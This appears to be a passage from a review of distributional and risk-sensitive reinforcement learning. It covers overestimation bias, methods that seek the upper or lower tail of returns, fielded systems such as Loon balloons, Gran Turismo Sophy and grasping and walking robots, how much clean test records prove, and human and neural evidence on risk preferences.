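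Separating the two uncertainties does not solve the problem if the agent then adds them together. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, argue that agents that do this take excessive risks. After enough trials, the epistemic part of C's bonus is close to zero, but C's aleatoric standard deviation is still 21.8. If the agent added that at full weight, C would score 26.8 against 10 for A, and further trials would not change this.

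Malekzadeh and colleagues' own agent instead subtracts the variance of the return from its mean. On two Atari games and a highway driving simulator, with ten runs each, it earned more reward than agents whose bonuses used epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or the sum of the two. The argument about risk-taking is sound, but the experiments hardly test it. The researchers report cumulative reward, not collisions or risks taken, and the agents differ in much more than how they combine the uncertainties.

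### Trusting the luckiest estimate

An agent without any bonus can still favour luck, through its own errors. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the agent's estimate of each is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, which averages 10.5. In general, for errors U(a) that average zero:

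E[max (Q(s,a) + U(a))] ≥ max Q(s,a)

Bootstrapping spreads this overestimation because the agent trains its estimates for earlier states on the inflated maximum. If every state offered such a choice, with fresh errors each time and γ = 0.99, the bias could build up to about 50.

Scalar agents have this problem too, and it matters most for safety when losses are rare. Suppose an agent has tried five different actions, all like B, ten times each. Each action has a 60% chance of having shown no loss, so the chance that at least one has shown none is 99%. That action looks like a certain 12, so the agent chooses it over the safe 10. When an agent searches among many actions, it is likely to find one whose danger it has not yet seen.

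Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, use quantiles to reduce overestimation bias. Their method, truncated quantile critics (TQC), trains five critics with 25 quantiles each. To build a training target, it pools the 125 values for the next state and action, sorts them, and drops the highest, typically ten (8%). All five critics learn from the remaining values. If one critic greatly overestimates an action, most of the dropped values come from that critic. The policy maximises the ordinary mean of the critics' outputs because these already reflect the truncation.

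The method outscored soft actor-critic, on which it builds, on all five simulated robots. The scores are averages over ten training runs, in thousands:

| Robot | Soft actor-critic | TQC | Share of quantiles dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.86 | 3.71 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 12.41 | 18.09 | 0% |
| Walker2d | 5.76 | 7.03 | 8% |
| Ant | 6.16 | 8.01 | 8% |
| Humanoid | 7.76 | 9.54 | 8% |

For each robot, Kuznetsov and colleagues chose separately how many values to drop per critic. The largest gain came on HalfCheetah, where dropping none worked best, so that gain must have come from larger networks, quantile learning and the use of several critics. Truncation was essential on Humanoid, where dropping two or three values per critic worked best and dropping none or five did worse.

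Truncation removes the highest predicted returns, whether they are errors or real possibilities. Averaging the lowest 92% of outcomes is the same as taking CVaR at level 0.92, so TQC builds a mild form of dynamic CVaR into its critics. With ideal quantiles, it would reduce action C's value from 5 to 0, because all of C's winnings lie in the top 8%. Action B's value would fall only from 10.4 to about 10.3, still above A's. TQC therefore protects well against falsely predicted high returns but very little against rare disasters. Its critics also no longer estimate the true return distribution. Kuznetsov and colleagues write that little is known about how aleatoric uncertainty and overestimation are connected.

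### When one success is enough

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to prefer lucky outcomes. AlphaTensor, a program from Google DeepMind, searches for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. It does this by playing a game in which each move adds one multiplication, so a shorter game means a faster method. A thousand long games are acceptable if they lead to one short game, because they use only computing time and the short game yields a method that anyone can check and reuse.

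AlphaTensor's neural network outputs a distribution of future returns, which helps guide a tree search over possible moves (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). Fawzi and colleagues, who introduced AlphaTensor in 2022, made the search risk-seeking by scoring positions with the upper quantiles of this distribution instead of the mean. AlphaTensor's successor for quantum computing also outputs a distribution of returns (*Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, 2024).

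*Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search* (2023) applies a similar search to a problem about networks of points and lines. Tree search normally values a position by averaging the positions that follow it, but the paper notes that taking their maximum might seem more suitable when only the best result counts. Neither this problem nor AlphaTensor's game involves chance, so the same moves always give the same return and a high score cannot come from luck. The value network can still be wrong about an unexplored position, but such an error only wastes some search.

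Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, build the preference into training itself. Their method, TailRL, is for models that can produce many answers to the same question. If p(τ) is the probability that an answer's reward exceeds a threshold τ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean reward is the integral of p(τ) over all thresholds. TailRL instead maximises:

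∫ log p(τ) dτ

The slope of the logarithm is 1/p, so a threshold that the model passes 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight of one it always passes. In practice, the method samples a group of answers and, at each threshold, divides one unit of credit equally among the answers that exceed it. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Each gets 0.05 in credit for the thresholds up to 0.2, and the best answer also gets all 0.7 for the thresholds above that. Its total of 0.75 is 15 times the credit of each other answer, although its reward is only 4.5 times as high.

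The clearest results come from a task in which a small language model rewrites C++ programs to run faster. A rewrite that fails any test earns 0, and a correct one earns its speed-up factor, so copying the original earns 1. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. Two standard methods that maximise mean reward, GRPO and RLOO, soon learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, and both methods' mean reward settled just below 1. TailRL kept producing risky rewrites and was correct less often, but its mean reward reached 2.92. On 878 new problems, its best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, while the best attempts from the other two methods were no faster than the input.

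In this task, TailRL thus also achieved a higher average reward, which the other methods were meant to maximise. Favouring the upper tail helped the model escape safe but mediocre behaviour. Results in mazes were similar. When the initial model found a shortest path in only about one attempt in ten thousand, TailRL learned, while the standard methods did not learn reliably. But with a similarly weak initial model and only four attempts per maze, even TailRL learned little, because good paths almost never appeared in the sample.

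TailRL computes its weights directly from sampled rewards, so it needs no critic. Like a cautious agent, an agent that seeks the upper tail can therefore be trained without a learned return distribution.

### Optimism in the service of caution

An agent can be optimistic about what it doesn't yet know and still be cautious about chance. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) use this optimism to learn a policy with a high CVaR from less experience. Before comparing actions, their agent, a version of C51, takes probability c/√n from the lowest returns in each distribution and moves it to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times it has tried that action in that state. It then chooses the action with the highest CVaR. The shift shrinks as the agent tries that particular action more often, unlike the bonus of Mavrin and colleagues,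 which shrinks with time.

With c = 1 and CVaR at level 0.1, the shift after 100 trials of action B is 0.1, which removes the whole 5% chance of loss. B's optimistic CVaR is then 12, so the agent prefers B to A. If losses arrive at their true rate, the agent keeps choosing B until B's optimistic CVaR falls below 10, which takes about 520 trials and about 26 losses. The agent ends up cautious, but only after suffering real losses. Keramati and colleagues say that their method suits settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

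They tested it on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chooses an insulin dose after each meal. They tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested on three others, with ten runs each. The comparison agent was the same except that it explored by taking random actions. The share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar was:

| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
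|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

This is good evidence that the way an agent explores affects its safety during training, because the two agents share a critic and a risk measure. Random actions are dangerous too, and they teach the agent more slowly. The theory is less complete, since Keramati and colleagues proved that the shifted estimates converge and are optimistic for a fixed policy, but not that the agent finds the best cautious policy. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) later used the same shift for exponential utility and proved limits on how much the agent loses while it learns.

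Exploration does not require optimism. Markowitz (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, found that moderately pessimistic training, which gives more weight to episodes where the agent does badly, improved exploration in six simulated safety tasks. Without a limit on cost, this training could both reduce cost and raise reward. A plausible reason is that the agent learns from its failures what it still has to improve.

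An agent's caution can also vary from state to state. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) set the risk level at each step according to how unfamiliar the state is. They measure unfamiliarity by one network's error in predicting the output of another, fixed network, because this error is large for inputs unlike those in training. On simulated walking robots, failure rates were up to seven times lower than those of other agents, including agents with a fixed risk level. The sevenfold reduction is the best case, but the method addresses a real weakness of any fixed preference, optimistic or pessimistic, which is that it doesn't adjust to unfamiliar states.

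### Does the success recur, and what do failures cost?

A designer can check whether an agent's high returns are real or due to luck by repeating the chosen action. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 actions once each, every action has a true mean return of 0, and the results vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best result will be about 3.2, but fresh trials of the same action will average 0. If the true means also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best result will be about 4.6 and fresh trials will average about 2.3, so about half of the apparent success is real. The fresh trials must not be used to choose the action, or luck will inflate their average too.

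If people will use the policy, the designer should restart it many times from the same state, as Prasad did in the audit of learned risk. If they will use a program, the designer should time it again on new inputs. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured speed on a simulated processor that always gives the same time for the same run, so random variation in timing could not produce a false gain, but the gain may differ on other inputs. In one of their examples, TailRL's rewrite of a program that compares two words ran 27 times as fast as the original. The rewrite fills in the same table by the same rule, and saves time mainly by simplifying input and output and by not clearing a million table cells first. On long words, where filling the table takes most of the time, the gain would probably be much smaller.

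The size of the loss from each failure matters as much as recurrence. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent fails (1 − p)/p times on average before its first success. Seeking that success is worthwhile only if its value exceeds this number times the loss from one failure. At p = 0.01, the agent fails 99 times on average. The total loss is about 1 if each failure wastes 0.01 worth of computing, but 1,980 if each loses 20, the size of a loss from action B.

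The calculation also depends on someone recognising a failure before it does harm. With a complete set of tests, a user of the TailRL model can generate 1,024 programs, discard the wrong ones and keep the fastest. A user who runs the model's first program without testing it would be safer with a model that copies the input.

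## Evidence from fielded systems: balloons, robots and racing agents

Engineers have used distributional critics to control high-altitude balloons, robot arms and walking robots, and to race against human drivers. These systems must cope with weather, objects or people that no simulator reproduces exactly. But most of them act on the mean of the learned distribution and rely on other safeguards to prevent accidents. Of the systems described here, only the grasping robots were used to compare a distributional critic directly with a scalar one on real machines.

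### Balloons that act on the mean

Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere, steered each balloon by moving it up or down into winds that blew in a useful direction. In 2019 it began to test a learned controller against StationSeeker, its hand-designed controller. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the learned controller as a QR-DQN agent with 51 quantiles. QR-DQN normally chooses the action with the highest mean return, so the controller had no built-in aversion to risk.

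Candido (2020), Loon's chief technology officer, reports two flight tests in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In July 2019, one balloon with the learned controller and one with StationSeeker flew near each other over Peru, and the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. A newer version then steered a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. It kept them within 50 km of the target more often than StationSeeker did, and used less power. StationSeeker tended to move balloons quickly towards the target and overshoot, while the learned controller let them drift slowly within the 50 km radius.

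The Pacific test was demanding because StationSeeker was already very good at that location. The test also shows that a controller trained in simulation can work in real winds. One reason may be that the researchers added random noise to the wind data, as Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) explains, so the agent trained on a range of possible conditions. But the test compared a learned controller with a hand-designed one, so a scalar agent with the same simulator and training might have done just as well.

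The flights provide even less evidence about accidents. Candido compares time in range and power use, and balloons routinely leave the circle. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the agent stayed within 50 km about 55% of the time on average. Loon relied on other means to prevent accidents. Its engineers wrapped the neural network in a "safety assurance layer", and the balloons carried Loon's flight termination and descent systems. According to Loon's *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, flight engineers also monitored every balloon around the clock. Loon moved the learned controller into normal operations before closing in 2021.

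### A racing agent trained with collision penalties

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gran Turismo Sophy, which also acts on the mean. Its two critics each learn 32 quantiles of the return, and its policy maximises the lower of their two averages. The agent raced in the same PlayStation game in which it had trained, so the races tested it against new human opponents but not new physics. A team of four agents lost to four top drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

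Wurman and colleagues compared their agent, which had a quantile critic, with one that had a scalar critic. They trained each kind five times on one track and found that the agent would not have beaten the best human lap time without the quantile critic. This is good evidence that learning a distribution improved driving, but the test measured lap times on an empty track, not collisions.

The agent's restraint around other cars had several sources, none of which required a return distribution. The reward included a penalty for any collision, whoever was at fault, and extra penalties for hitting a car from behind. When the researchers removed parts of these penalties, the agent became much more aggressive, and test drivers and race officials judged it too unsportsmanlike. Raising the general collision penalty instead made it very timid. An agent trained only against the game's slower built-in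 drivers also became too aggressive. Finally, a committee watched videos, compared collision counts and chose which trained policy would race.

Even so, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact in the fastest race of the rematch, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. One agent collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place. The agent recovered and won, which was possible only because a crash in the game does no lasting damage.

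### A distribution reduced to a label

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes with two robot arms. Its critic learns to predict a distribution over 201 bins of possible returns. The robot loses 1 point for each time step and a large fixed amount if the task fails. The critic learns from the returns of complete episodes, so it avoids the errors that bootstrapping can add.

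The training method reduces this distribution to its mean, then scores each recorded action by how much it improved on that mean. Suppose the critic predicts that a robot needs 100 more steps, and 50 steps later predicts that it needs only 30. The predicted total has fallen from 100 steps to 80, so the action gets a score of 20. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method labels the action "positive". The policy trains on both good and bad actions with their labels attached, and receives the positive label as an instruction when the robot is working.

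A small chance of failure therefore matters only through its effect on the mean. If the penalty for failure equals 1,000 steps, an action that saves 20 steps but adds a 1% chance of failure still gains about 10 steps on average, and the method could label it positive. The failure penalty set by the designer determines how much risk the robot takes to save time.

Training on the robots' own experience roughly halved the failure rate on the harder tasks and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. For box assembly, each of two rounds of training used 600 autonomous trials and 360 trials in which an expert could take over. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. In most box assembly failures, the robot ran out of time rather than breaking anything.

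These are real gains in reliability, but it is hard to tell what caused them. People judged whether each episode had succeeded, and experts' corrections showed the robot how to avoid large mistakes. The method always labelled these corrections positive. Amin and colleagues compared their way of training the policy with two alternatives that used the same data. Those comparisons test how the policy learns from the critic's estimates, but not whether the critic needs to learn a distribution.

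### Grasping with different critics and risk rules

The most informative experiment is an older one, reported in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019). Bodnar, Li and colleagues started from QT-Opt, a scalar method that chooses a robot arm's movements from camera images, and built one version that learns 100 fixed quantiles, as QR-DQN does, and one based on IQN. All the agents learned from the same store of about 560,000 real grasping episodes. To test each agent, seven robots each tried to empty a bin of six objects five times, for a total of 210 attempts per agent.

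Some agents used CVaR, and others used the Wang measure, which shifts weight smoothly towards bad or good outcomes without discarding any part of the distribution:

| Critic | Rule for choosing actions | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Mean | 70.0% |
| Fixed quantiles | Mean | 79.5% |
| IQN | Mean | 82.0% |
| IQN | CVaR at 0.4 | 85.2% |
| IQN | Wang, risk-averse | 87.6% |
| IQN | Wang, risk-seeking | 78.1% |

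Replacing the scalar critic with IQN raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, nearly three standard errors, although both agents acted on the mean. Acting on the risk-averse Wang measure instead of the mean added 5.6 points, about 1.6 standard errors, which could be due to chance. The standard errors also exclude variation between training runs. In simulation, distributional critics had little or no advantage when they learned only from stored data, so the large gain on real robots may depend on the data. Other conditions can matter more than the critic, since QT-Opt originally achieved 96% on a different robot with different objects.

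Bodnar and colleagues also counted the gripper fingers that came off during hard contact with the bin or the objects. The scalar agent lost four in 210 attempts, and the two distributional agents that acted on the mean together lost four in 420. The three risk-averse agents lost one in total in 630 attempts, while the risk-seeking agent lost four in 210. The researchers regard this as a sign that risk aversion makes control safer, but acknowledge that the counts are too small for statistical significance. If the risk-averse agents and the two distributional agents that acted on the mean had the same underlying breakage rate, a split at least this favourable to risk aversion would still occur about 9% of the time.

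The reward in this task was 1 for a successful grasp, minus 0.01 per step, with no penalty for breaking a finger. The risk-averse agents can therefore have avoided damage only indirectly, perhaps because forceful contact also made a grasp less certain. They often repositioned the gripper or moved an object before trying to lift it. The agent that used CVaR dropped badly held objects and picked them up again. But with paper cup sleeves, which were hard to grip, the risk-averse agents often kept searching for a better position and never attempted a grasp. This is harmless in a test bin but would be a failure in practical use.

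### Caution that an operator can set

A fixed risk measure suits some situations better than others. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal whose operator can change its caution while it walks. The setting, β, controls the Wang measure. The measure gives the worst fraction τ of returns a total weight of:

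g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β)

Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. At β = 0 the measure equals the mean. At β = 1.5, the 5% chance of loss in action B from the earlier examples gets a weight of 44%, and B's score falls from 10.4 to about −2.2. At β = −1.5 the loss gets a weight below 0.1%, and B scores almost 12. An agent would therefore choose action A, with its certain return of 10, at the cautious setting of β = 1.5, and B at the bold setting of β = −1.5.

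During training in a simulator, the researchers drew β at random and gave it to the policy as an input. The critic's quantiles, weighted by the Wang measure, determined which actions the policy learned to repeat. The trained policy can act without the critic, so the operator's choice of β selects among behaviours already learned, without recalculating risk.

On the real robot, the researchers commanded ANYmal to walk up steps of two heights at 1.2 metres per second. They counted a failure whenever the robot tried to climb and did not succeed, whether or not it fell:

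| Step | Setting | Refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm | Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm | Bold | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm | Cautious | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Bold | 0 | 7 | 0 |

(The counts follow from the published percentages, which fit eight tries per setting on the low step and seven on the high one. The paper's text gives these numbers the other way round.)

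On the high step, which the robot could not climb at any setting, caution prevented most of the failed attempts. Luck alone would very rarely produce a difference of one failure against seven. On the low step, the bold setting failed least often. Caution helped when the right decision was not to climb, but it did not make the robot better at climbing. Using the cautious setting everywhere could therefore lead to more failed climbs on steps the robot can manage.

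The hardware test had no agent with a scalar critic. In simulation, Schneider and colleagues found that learning a distribution did not help when the agent maximised the mean. Its return was 27.6, compared with 27.9 for the scalar method. They also made scalar agents' caution adjustable by using β to change the rewards. Those agents' behaviour also changed with the setting, but they earned lower returns, and one version stopped walking at its most cautious setting. Each method had only one training run, so this is modest evidence that a distributional critic makes it easier to build an agent with adjustable caution. The researchers left open how well the learned distributions match the robot's true returns.

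Other walking robots adjust their caution automatically. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) describes a robot that switches policy according to the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles of its critic's estimates (the interquartile range). This measure would miss the danger in action B, where both quantiles are 12 and the gap is zero. It could also react to risk that does not exist, since Prasad's audit found that critics often learn false spread. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) adapts with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options works best.

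### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, independently each time. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 clean trials, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

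Two of the three risk-averse grasping agents broke no fingers in 210 attempts each. Their true breakage rates could still be as high as 1.4%, not far below the 1.9% measured for the scalar agent. Amin and colleagues' espresso robot ran for 13 hours, enough time for 234 drinks at the test limit of 200 seconds each. Even if no drink involved a serious accident, the true accident rate could be as high as 1.3% per drink.

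For continuous operation, the rule applies to hours instead of trials. If the nearly 3,000 hours over the Pacific had passed without an accident, the accident rate could still be about one per 1,000 hours. Loon's balloons typically stayed up for hundreds of days. At one accident per 1,000 hours, a 200-day flight (4,800 hours) would have nearly five accidents on average.

Showing that one controller is safer than another is harder still. An experimenter needs about 4,700 trials of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. All of the hardware comparisons used far fewer.

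The rule also assumes independent trials. If a robot completes 300 trials in ten sessions, and its failures depend on something that changes only between sessions, such as the lighting, the evidence is closer to ten trials than 300. Up to 26% of sessions could then be dangerous. A trial may also look clean only because a human operator stepped in.

A record of clean trials also applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Wurman and colleagues found that policies saved at different points still differed slightly after average performance had stopped improving, with one a little better at overtaking and another at a difficult corner. Amin and colleagues give their robots a new policy after each round of data collection, so strictly the count of clean trials starts again each time, although earlier versions give some indication of what to expect.

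Testing under difficult conditions can provide more information from the same number of trials. Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the new policy succeeded 97% of the time from that position. If such a position occurred in one fold out of 100, the remaining 3% failure rate would add 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Measuring that contribution in ordinary use would take many thousands of folds, whereas a few hundred from the difficult position give a usable estimate.

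## Human risk preferences: choice experiments, neural recordings and learned preferences

Even a well-tested agent can be more or less willing to take a risk than its users are. Designers often choose conditional value at risk (CVaR) because it is cautious and easy to compute, but people weigh probabilities differently from CVaR. Their attitudes to risk also depend on how they learned about a gamble and how a loss would affect their later prospects.

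### How people weigh outcomes and chances

The best-known description of human choice under risk is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Its value function measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as a person's present wealth. In the 1992 version, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88, and a loss of the same size has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. A loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and doubling the size of a gain or loss multiplies its value by about 1.84.

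A weighting function then replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)^(1/k)

With k = 0.71, the value used for one of the IQN Atari agents, the probability weighting function of cumulative prospect theory gives a 1% chance a weight of about 3.6% and a 50% chance a weight of 46%. Gagne and Dayan (2021) point out in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* that this function belongs to the same family of risk measures as CVaR. A distributional agent can therefore apply it to its quantiles, although the full theory also needs a reference point and loss aversion.

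CVaR at level 0.1 weights outcomes very differently. It raises the weight of a 1% worst outcome to 10% and ignores the best 90% of outcomes, including the rare large gains that people overweight. The table compares the two rules on gambles that have the same mean as the certain alternative, using k = 0.71 for both gains and losses:

| Gamble | Certain alternative | Prospect theory picks | CVaR at 0.1 picks |
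|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of gaining 100 | Gain 5 | Gamble | Certain gain |
| 95% chance of gaining 100 | Gain 95 | Certain gain | Certain gain |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | Lose 5 | Certain loss | Certain loss |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | Lose 95 | Gamble | Certain loss |

The first gamble resembles a lottery ticket, and the certain loss in the third row resembles an insurance premium. Many people buy both. A CVaR-greedy agent with any risk level below 1 would buy only the insurance, because the CVaR of a gamble at those levels is always below its mean.

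Matching human risk preferences more closely does not necessarily make an agent perform better. Markowitz trained agents on prospect theory's utility and weighting functions, but the pessimistic training described earlier worked better.

Prospect theory mainly describes choices in which people are told the odds. When people have to learn the odds by trying the options, they tend to underweight rare events instead. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. Small samples are part of the explanation. Someone who tries an option 50 times has a 61% chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 1% chance of occurring on each try. People may also rely too much on their most recent trials.

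Like people, reinforcement learning agents learn from experience, and a critic with too few quantiles or too little data misses rare losses. Missing them may make the agent more like people, but it also makes the agent less safe.

### Risk aversion in the two-step task

Gagne and Dayan tested whether CVaR could describe how people make a short sequence of decisions. They used existing data from the two-step task, a standard experiment on planning. In each of 200 trials, a person picks one of two images. Each image usually leads to a particular second stage, but 30% of the time it leads to the other stage. The person then picks one of two coloured squares and receives either a reward or nothing. The chance of reward for each square drifts during the experiment, so people have to keep learning.

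The model represents a person's belief about each option's chance of reward by a mean and a variance. The variance shrinks when the person tries the option and grows when they don't. The person then tends to choose the option whose belief has the higher CVaR, at a level α that the researchers estimate for each person. At α = 1, the choice depends only on the mean.

For 40.2% of the 792 people who responded in every trial, the CVaR model fit better than the version that used only means, after a penalty for its two extra parameters. Many of these people had an α below 0.2, which is strong risk aversion for a game with very low stakes. Averaged over everyone, the fit improved only slightly, from 371.5 to 368.8 on a measure where lower is better.

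Earlier models had explained the same behaviour as habit or slow learning. In one simulation, a person repeatedly chooses option A, which then stops giving any reward. The simulated person switches to B on trial 10 with α = 1, but waits until trial 13 with α = 0.1 because B is less familiar. A researcher whose model leaves out risk aversion would conclude from the delay that this person learns slowly or likes to repeat choices.

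However, the variance in the model describes epistemic uncertainty about the reward probabilities, so the study measures something other than a dislike of chance. Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that their measure combines epistemic uncertainty with chance. The CVaR of the reward itself could not explain these choices. An option that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and one that pays 1 with probability 0.4 both have a CVaR of 0 at level 0.2, because the worst fifth of outcomes are all 0. The results are good evidence that many people avoid options they know little about, but much weaker evidence that people would agree with the choices of a CVaR-greedy agent given the true odds.

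Gagne and Dayan also asked which version of CVaR people might use over several steps. Their "fixed" version is CVaR-greedy choice, the "precommitted" version optimises static CVaR, and the "nested" version optimises dynamic CVaR. They compared the three on a grid where the reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling into lava at the bottom. Every move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often.

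At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even beside the lava, because its original plan allowed for bad outcomes such as reaching those squares. The fixed agent also starts by heading right, but abandons its plan and turns back after a slip. The nested agent heads left from the start to quit, which carries a certain penalty, unless it slips into the lava on the way.

The two-step task is too simple to show which agent people resemble, and all three versions gave equivalent results for the 792 people. People may not resemble any of the agents. Gagne and Dayan cite evidence that people take more risk after a loss only while the loss is not final, as when a share they still own has fallen in price. They suggest that people might keep to a plan until an outcome seems irreversible, and only then reassess the risk.

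### Risk attitudes that change with the dynamics of wealth

If each person had one stable attitude to risk, a designer could measure it once and build it into an agent. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's attitudes are this stable in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, a study of 58 people in Copenhagen. Each person did two sessions, starting each task with 1,000 points. In the additive session, each of nine images added or removed a fixed number of points. In the multiplicative session, each image multiplied their points by a fixed factor between 0.427 and 2.164.

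After learning what the images did, people made 160 choices per session, each between two pairs of images. A fair coin toss determined which image of the chosen pair took effect. Their points determined a real payment of about $75 on average.

The best strategy differs between the sessions because multiplied losses compound. A pair with factors 2.164 and 0.427 multiplies a person's points by 1.30 on average, but one win and one loss together multiply them by 0.92. After 20 tosses, a typical player would have less than half their starting points, while a few very lucky players would raise the average to about 177 times the starting points. A pair with factors 1.006 and 1.184 has a mean of only 1.10, but it increases a typical player's points by 9% per toss.

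Skjold and colleagues described each person's choices with a utility function for wealth x:

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), or ln x when η = 1

A higher η means more risk aversion. A person whose attitude to risk is stable should have the same η in both sessions. Someone who wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible over time should have an η of 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative one.

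The group estimates of η were 1.06 in the multiplicative session and 0.10 in the other, close to the values for fastest growth. All 58 people had a higher η in the multiplicative session. The model pulls each person's estimate towards the group's, which makes people look more alike than they may be. People who were more cautious in one session still tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44, but the type of session mattered far more than these personal differences.

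An earlier experiment with 18 people, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), found a similar change. Critics objected that its two conditions differed in other ways, such as the wealth people could expect to reach. The new experiment removed several of these differences by showing people their current wealth and applying every choice to it immediately.

These results count against giving an agent one fixed level of caution measured in people. A level measured when losses add up would be too low for someone whose losses compound, such as an investor who reinvests everything. A scalar agent, which has no return distribution, would reproduce the change in caution if its reward were the change in points in the additive session and the change in the logarithm of points in the multiplicative one.

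The experiment has little bearing on disasters, because every gamble was a coin toss, with no rare outcomes, and nobody could lose their own money. People's choices closely matched the growth theory, but a simpler habit than calculating growth rates might lead to similar choices.

### Distributional codes in the brain

Neurons that release dopamine fire faster than usual when a reward is better than predicted and slower when it is worse. The standard theory holds that they all signal the same error, measured from one prediction of the average reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that each neuron has its own prediction V, which changes after a reward r as follows:

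V ← V + a⁺(r − V) if r is above V, or V + a⁻(r − V) if it is below

Suppose the reward is 2 or 6 with equal probability. A neuron that learns equally fast from rewards above and below its prediction (a⁺ = a⁻) settles around the mean of 4. One that learns nine times as fast from rewards above its prediction as from those below settles around 5.6, and one with the opposite bias settles around 2.4. These predictions are called expectiles, and a large enough set of them describes the whole distribution. If the reward is always 4, every neuron predicts 4.

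Dabney and colleagues tested the proposal on recordings of single neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the mouse midbrain. For each neuron they estimated the reversal point, the reward size above which its firing increases rather than decreases. Under the standard theory, all neurons should have the same reversal point, apart from noise. But in one mouse, the same 5-microlitre reward raised the firing of some neurons and lowered that of others. Neurons with high reversal points also responded relatively strongly to good surprises, as the proposal predicts. A simulation of the standard theory with added noise did not reproduce this pattern. The researchers also reconstructed an approximate reward distribution from the neurons' responses.

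Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found similar signs in two macaque monkeys. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in learning and decisions, they studied 41 neurons whose activity reflected prediction errors. Reversal points estimated from one half of the trials correlated with those from the other half (0.44), so the differences between neurons were not just noise. Reversal points also correlated with how strongly each neuron responded to good surprises compared with bad ones (0.41).

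In a second task, where the value of each cue kept changing, some neurons updated their predictions faster after good surprises and others after bad ones. This is more direct evidence of the proposed learning rule because it shows predictions changing over time. Muller and colleagues found no clear evidence of the code in two other prefrontal regions, but few of the neurons recorded there signalled prediction errors.

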